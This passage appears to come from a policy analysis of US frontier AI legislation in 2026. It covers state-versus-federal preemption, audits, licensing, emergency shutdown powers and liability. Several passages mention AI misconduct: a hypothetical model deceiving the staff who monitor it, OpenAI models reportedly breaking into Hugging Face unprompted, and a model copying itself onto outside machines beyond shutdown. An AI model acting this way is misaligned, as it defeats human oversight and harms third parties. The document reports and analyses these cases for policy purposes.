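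The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 17 September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the Targeted News Service. The revision makes the bill a minimum standard. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that it would not override stronger state laws, and neither would Schiff's MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has instead proposed a bill that would displace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and require developers to report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary from her office.

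| Measure | Effect on state law | Federal safety duties for developers? | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Bare ban | No | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Lawsuits and funding conditions | No | In force |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year ceiling on rules for AI development | Yes | Frontier parts became the FRONTIER Act |
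| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Ceiling on three subjects | Yes | Introduced; not law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Floor | Yes | Summary published; not law |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Floor | Yes | Not law |
| Blackburn's bill | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules | Yes | Not law |

A federal floor that leaves state laws in place may be harder to pass, because Republicans who mainly want to stop state regulation have less reason to vote for federal duties on top of it. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan's acceptance made the June draft bipartisan.

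### A developer in California and New York

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion offers a model in California and New York that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Once New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the company will be a large frontier developer under both states' laws. It can probably use one safety framework and one release report for both, since the wording is so similar. New York, unlike California, also requires an up-to-date filing on the company's ownership and business.

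At noon on 1 March 2027, the company discovers that someone has stolen its model's weights, though nobody has been hurt. It also discovers that the model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, outside any test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Neither state requires the company to report the theft, because the theft has caused no injury. Both require it to report the deception, New York by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. These duties differ but don't conflict, because the company can meet both deadlines by sending the same facts to both offices by New York's deadline.

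Suppose Congress had enacted the federal duties in the June draft. The company would have to report the theft to the Commerce Department's testing centre by 16 March, because the draft's definition of an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, did not require actual harm. But the definition left out deception, so the company's duties there would depend on which form of preemption Congress had chosen.

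| Duty | Today's state laws | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | Bare ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Both states | Federal | Federal and both states | None |
| Report the theft | None | Federal, 15 days | Federal, 15 days | None |
| Report the deception | New York, 72 hours; California, 15 days | None, unless it fits another category | New York, 72 hours; California, 15 days | None |
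| File ownership details | New York | None | New York | None |
| Hire an outside auditor | None | Federal, within a year and then every six months | Federal, within a year and then every six months | None |
| Largest fine | California, $1 million per violation; New York, $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day | Federal and state fines | None under these laws |

Compared with today's state laws, the ceiling would give the public more protection against theft and poor controls, but less against a deceptive model. The July bill would have removed that weakness, since its definition of an incident covered both theft and deception. Under a bare ban, the company would still face general laws on fraud and negligence, and it might report both discoveries voluntarily, but no frontier safety law would require it to tell anyone about them.

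A ceiling could also reduce protection for employees. As Bullock points out, the June draft protected only reports of violations of federal law. SB 53 also protects reports of serious dangers that break no law. If a court held that the ceiling displaced all of SB 53, an engineer who reported a lawful but dangerous training run could lose that protection.

### The case for one standard

Sponsors of the July bill wanted uniform national rules "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and about 11 percent became law, according to Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. Most AI companies could reasonably find at least 110 new laws in a year hard to follow.

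The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, however. Many of the bills dealt with issues such as fake videos and consumer protection. Only three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and those laws have much the same structure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same core requirement, a published safety protocol, in the 2025 bills from California, New York and Michigan. No developer appears to have identified a case where obeying one state's frontier law would mean breaking another's.

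No one has published a figure for what it costs a developer to comply with three frontier laws instead of one. If each extra state required ten full-time staff at $500,000 each, a deliberately high guess, compliance would cost $5 million a year per state. That is 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties, and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even 50 such laws would cost the larger company only 0.5 percent of revenue. The burden could be much heavier if states began to require different tests before each release, because the tests could also delay a model.

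Frazier and Thierer object in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few large Democratic states are imposing costly rules on everyone else. This complaint is fair for some rules. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California, so a California rule on training would in effect apply in Texas, where nobody voted for it. A rule that requires developers to send California a report affects Texans much less.

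National security is a better argument for federal involvement. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and a state emergency office cannot. The federal government also controls exports and negotiates with allies. But these advantages are reasons to add federal duties, which Congress could do just as well with minimum rules that states may exceed as with a standard that they may not. Uniformity matters more for orders to stop or restrict a model than for disclosure rules, which don't put developers under contradictory orders. A developer could not obey both a state that told it to shut a model down and a federal agency that needed the model to keep running.

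### The case for state laws

States legislated while Congress did not, and their laws have already served as trials for federal ones. Bullock notes that the June federal draft copied parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word. The Hugging Face breach showed that SB 53 defined an incident too narrowly, and the federal draft partly corrected this. Illinois's law will soon show how compulsory audits work, and New York's will show how much difference a specialist office makes. No state can observe enough disasters to learn which law prevents them, but these trials can reveal which reports are useless and which duties companies evade.

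State laws are also a safeguard against a weak federal regulator. Bullock observes that Lutnick, whose department would run the federal scheme, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the department wrote weak rules or rarely enforced them, a federal ceiling would prevent states from compensating with stricter ones. The July bill reduced this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, but they could not have made those duties stricter.

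Developers have good reason to want early preemption of state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined one frontier developer's blueprint for regulation and found that it described preemption in far more detail than methods for measuring risk. Congress can override a state law in one sentence, but officials may need years to develop a reliable test, so if both efforts start together, developers could benefit years before the public does.

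Congress could reduce duplication without setting a ceiling on state requirements. SB 53 already allows California to accept an incident report filed under an equivalent federal rule, and other states could do the same for safety plans and audits. A developer would then prepare one set of documents for most purposes, and each state could still require more where the federal rule fell short. If Congress does set a ceiling, it would leave the smallest gap in safety rules by displacing only state duties that federal law also imposes, and only once the federal versions are in force. Even then, states would have to rely on Congress or the federal regulator to address new risks in those areas.

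## Legal powers to correct, block or penalise developers

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, but it cannot order the developer to fix an unsafe model or block the model's release. Several bills in Congress would give federal officials such powers, but none has become law. These powers would conflict with deregulation more directly than disclosure or voluntary testing does, because officials could overrule a developer's decisions about its own model.

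The table shows the bills as they stood in early December 2026. It draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the last bill listed in September 2025.

| Bill | Coverage | Who tests | Strongest power | Start |
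| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for bigger developers | Auditors, and licensed private verifiers for the biggest developers | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Audits within a year; verifiers up to a year after Commerce licenses the first |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Advanced AI | Private verifiers | Government can block a dangerous model | Summary published on 19 November, with the text to follow |
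| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Once Commerce has a licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, including those for internal use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful AI systems | No testing duty in the sponsors' summary | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | No date in the sponsors' summary |
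| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | Programme begins within 90 days |

### What existing law already allows

Trump maintains that the government already has the powers it needs. It has many, but Congress wrote most of them for other purposes.

Criminal law works best against people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally, and other federal laws punish anyone who makes a biological weapon or knowingly helps someone else do it. These laws are hard to apply to developers, because prosecutors have to prove what a person knew or intended. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently nobody had told them to, so there may be no one with the intent that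 the crime requires.

The FTC can treat a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2021 the commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. So a federal agency can already force a company to destroy a model. But the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind and can seek fines only if the company breaks an existing order. The Action Plan has also pushed the commission towards cancelling such orders, as it did with Rytr.

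Under state product liability law, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead over the death of a 14-year-old user.

The government's fastest power so far has been export control. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, and the Commerce Department used this rule to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The controls did not cover American users, so a developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export rules generally do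 not apply to technology that is already public, such as the weights of an open model. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so a developer has little prospect of a quick appeal.

Other emergency powers are less suitable. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. A model that escapes from an American data centre might not qualify. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect test results, is better suited to demanding information and prioritising government orders than to banning a product, and Congress has to keep renewing it.

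The Cato Institute would rely mainly on existing law, under a light-touch approach that its scholar Jennifer Huddleston set out in 2023. Officials would first examine which current rules apply to AI and remove those that get in the way. Congress would prevent a patchwork of state laws, public education would take priority over regulation, and the government would limit its own uses of AI to protect civil liberties. This approach suits most AI products, whose failures are small enough for courts and customers to deal with, and it gives officials fewer chances to abuse their power than any of the bills. It works much less well if a gap in the law becomes clear only after a disaster.

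### Corrections after a failed audit

An audit has more effect if someone can make the developer fix what the auditor finds. The July FRONTIER Act would create a process for "very large" developers, which it defines as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years:

1. The developer hires a private verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed, and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
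2. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate, for models it uses internally as well as those it releases.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the department at the same time. The report lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
4. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

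The bill largely lets the Commerce Department decide when a recommendation becomes an order. The department would have to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action". A developer that violated its duties under this part of the bill could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill also gives verifiers a better incentive to be strict than ordinary auditors have, since a lenient report could put a verifier out of business. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

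The standard is difficult to apply. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits but thinks it could cause a $10 trillion disaster. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000, since the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, which raises the expected harm to $200 billion. Nobody can currently measure these probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart, so honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions and a developer could contest either.

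Developers in the tier below, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would face only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) points out that these auditors would not need a licence. The developer would have to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days, which the September accord does not require.

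Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support this. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the department would have had until 28 August to write its licensing rules. If the department had then licensed the first verifier on 1 January 2028, developers would have had until 1 January 2029 to hire one, and the first report could have arrived as late as 1 July 2029.

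### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so understaffing delays its release. If officials have only a power to block, understaffing weakens that power, because a model goes on sale unless they act in time.

Schiff's MONITOR Act takes the licensing approach. Independent verification organisations would assess an advanced model, and the developer would need the government's approval to release it. In September's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and said legislation was needed to make all companies accept them.

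Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff working inside the companies would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release, which would close the main gap in the voluntary scheme. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because counting chips is more reliable than measuring how fast a model is improving.

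The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme before releasing a model, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that released one without doing so. The bill is milder than it first appears, because it sets no score that a model has to reach. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for longer-term federal oversight within 360 days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

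Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts, and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but is lighter, because officials would not judge the model. In reactions collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "light-touch" and praised it for leaving most of the industry alone.

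A developer could normally challenge a refusal of approval in court, unless Congress provided otherwise. Judges usually ask whether the agency followed the law and had adequate reasons, and they tend to defer to its technical judgement. Even a fast case can take months, so a company whose model is about three months ahead of the best open-weight one could win too late for the victory to be worth much. Most developers would probably negotiate, as OpenAI did in June. The approval procedure therefore matters more than the right to appeal, and a good licensing law would set a deadline for the decision and require officials to give written reasons.

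### Emergency shutdown

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would work like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. It lapses after 45 days.
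3. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives a copy. A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The smallest company in the "very large" tier averages about $4.6 million a day in revenue, so the maximum daily fine for a single violation would be more than twice its daily revenue.

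These rules would probably have changed what happened to Fable 5. An order would have needed evidence of a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless their only other source is an AI model. If Anthropic was right that older models could find the same software flaws, the Secretary would have struggled to show that Fable added a catastrophic risk. The government could still have acted on a serious bypass, but it would have had to explain its decision within weeks to a hearing officer and perhaps to a judge.

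New laws can also take powers away from officials. The July bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer use export controls for that purpose. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. In June, Anthropic had publicly supported a statutory power to block unsafe models.

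The AI Kill Switch Act from Lieu and Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide how the government responds to an incident, but the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to report incidents, preserve forensic records and maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The government's response would start with a slowdown and increase with the severity of the incident.

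A graduated response matters because a sudden shutdown can itself cause harm. If a hospital network and a power company both relied on a model, cutting them off without warning could endanger people unconnected to the incident. An official could instead stop the model from acting on its own but still let it answer questions. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says that the power would apply only in certain emergencies.

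Shutting down a closed model is technically fairly simple if every copy runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer could not shut down stolen weights, or a copy that a model had made of itself on someone else's machines. It would therefore have to track where its models were running, but the monitoring that METR examined at OpenAI had gaps. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that customers will trust AI agents with more important work if developers can reliably stop them. He may be right about cautious buyers such as banks, but nobody has shown that a legal shutdown duty would increase sales.

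### Liability after harm

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Some people who dislike regulation find it appealing because companies don't need permission to build or sell anything and can choose their own precautions. Courts get involved only when someone claims to have been harmed. The government doesn't have to know in advance which safeguards work, and insurers have an incentive to find out because they can charge careless developers more.

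Hawley, a Republican, has joined the Democratic senator Dick Durbin on a bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule would suit an incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which a model attacked an organisation that had no contract with its developer. It is less clear how the rule would apply when a criminal deliberately directed a model.

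The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, provided the law contains no blanket exemption. It warns that the developer blueprint it examined covered liability with only a single principle and gave courts no workable standard to apply.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion, well over what it costs. But the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its owners' expected losses by only $0.5 billion, and a company that followed its financial interest would not buy it.

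In 2024 Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed that courts should add punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, to charge it for the risk it imposed on others. If there were 100 such near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, each would carry an extra $10 billion. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But a court would struggle to establish that the number was 100 rather than 10 or 10,000. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and $10 billion would be 1,000 times the damages for a $10 million accident.

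Congress could instead require developers to carry insurance, as it does for operators of nuclear power stations, who must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But insurers would need to estimate the risk to set premiums, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base an estimate on.

Victims also have to prove what caused their injuries. If a criminal released a virus after getting advice from three AI models, a textbook and a friend, lawyers would struggle to show that the attack depended on any one model. The developer could argue that the criminal was responsible. It would also hold most of the useful evidence, such as the record of the conversations. But if the criminal had used an open-weight model at home, there might be no record at all. The Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve forensic records would help with incidents on a developer's own systems.

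A court case can also last for years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times before it ends. Liability therefore works well for frequent, limited harms, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's files. The disasters that frontier laws address require, as well as liability, rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

### Objections to stronger powers

Opponents doubt that officials know enough to judge a frontier model, and CAISI's lack of a permanent director gives them good reason. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that compulsory testing works only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release. An agency short of experts may end up relying on the company it oversees. American aviation regulators delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

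Private verifiers could recruit experts faster than the government, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be quicker and more independent. Officials can manage that number if Congress pays competitive salaries. Until it does, giving them the power to act in clear emergencies is more realistic than requiring them to approve every model.

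A second worry is that licences protect the companies that already have them. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, when it was ahead of most rivals, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can survive a long application better than a start-up can. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, says in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and spares smaller innovators. Its spending thresholds largely support his claim, but they also leave small developers with dangerous models outside the stricter tiers, and the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A licensing law has to favour established companies, leave out dangerous models from small developers, or let the regulator designate those models,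 as the EU's AI Office can.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Under the July bill, releasing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report on the model's risks. The bill therefore covers American developers before their models become impossible to recall, but it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts weights online. Because open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, blocking an American model can only delay criminals' access to its abilities, though defenders could use the delay to fix software. A block also prevents harm that only the closed model could cause, such as an accident inside its developer's own systems.

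People on the left and right both fear that officials would misuse a power to block. A president could threaten a company whose chief executive had criticised him, or delay one developer's model to help another. How officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June shows that they can apply such pressure without a licensing law. The July bill would reduce the scope for abuse by making orders expire, placing the burden of proof on the Secretary and allowing courts to review them. Its weak point is the appointment of the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would choose this official, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation.

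Developers could also threaten to leave the United States, but moving would not help them much under the July bill. It applies to any company that has trained a frontier model and operates in American commerce, so it would still cover a developer that moved its headquarters to Dubai but kept its American customers. Frontier developers also depend on enormous data centres, most of which are in the United States, and the US government controls exports of the chips they would need elsewhere. Over several years, though, strict limits on training could influence where companies build their next data centres. A rule that applied only to models on sale would give them less reason to move than a rule on training or internal use, but it would not address dangers that arise before release.

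### The new Congress and the veto

Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. These include the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as still pending in committee.

The new majority will probably be sympathetic. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. Her framework for AI legislation, released in October, includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A coalition had already asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative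 Institute for Family Studies.

Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so Democrats need Republican votes. Few Republicans have committed themselves. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined her revised FRONTIER Act. Moran has argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. His announcement with Lieu cites a survey in which 86 percent of voters, including a majority of Republicans, supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down.

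A veto is likely but not certain. Trump has called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", yet he signed an accord that allows its commitments to be put into law. Congress could attach a modest measure, such as compulsory audits, to a bill he wants or would find hard to reject. The annual defence bill is the usual choice, and in January 2021 Congress overrode his veto of one. The new majority can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature, which would at least reveal more about how officials used their powers over Anthropic and OpenAI.

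The starting dates could also affect the votes. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's successor takes office. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so for about eighteen months Trump's Commerce Secretary could order companies to halt without the tests and standards meant to guide such decisions. Democrats who distrust this administration would have to decide whether to give it that power.
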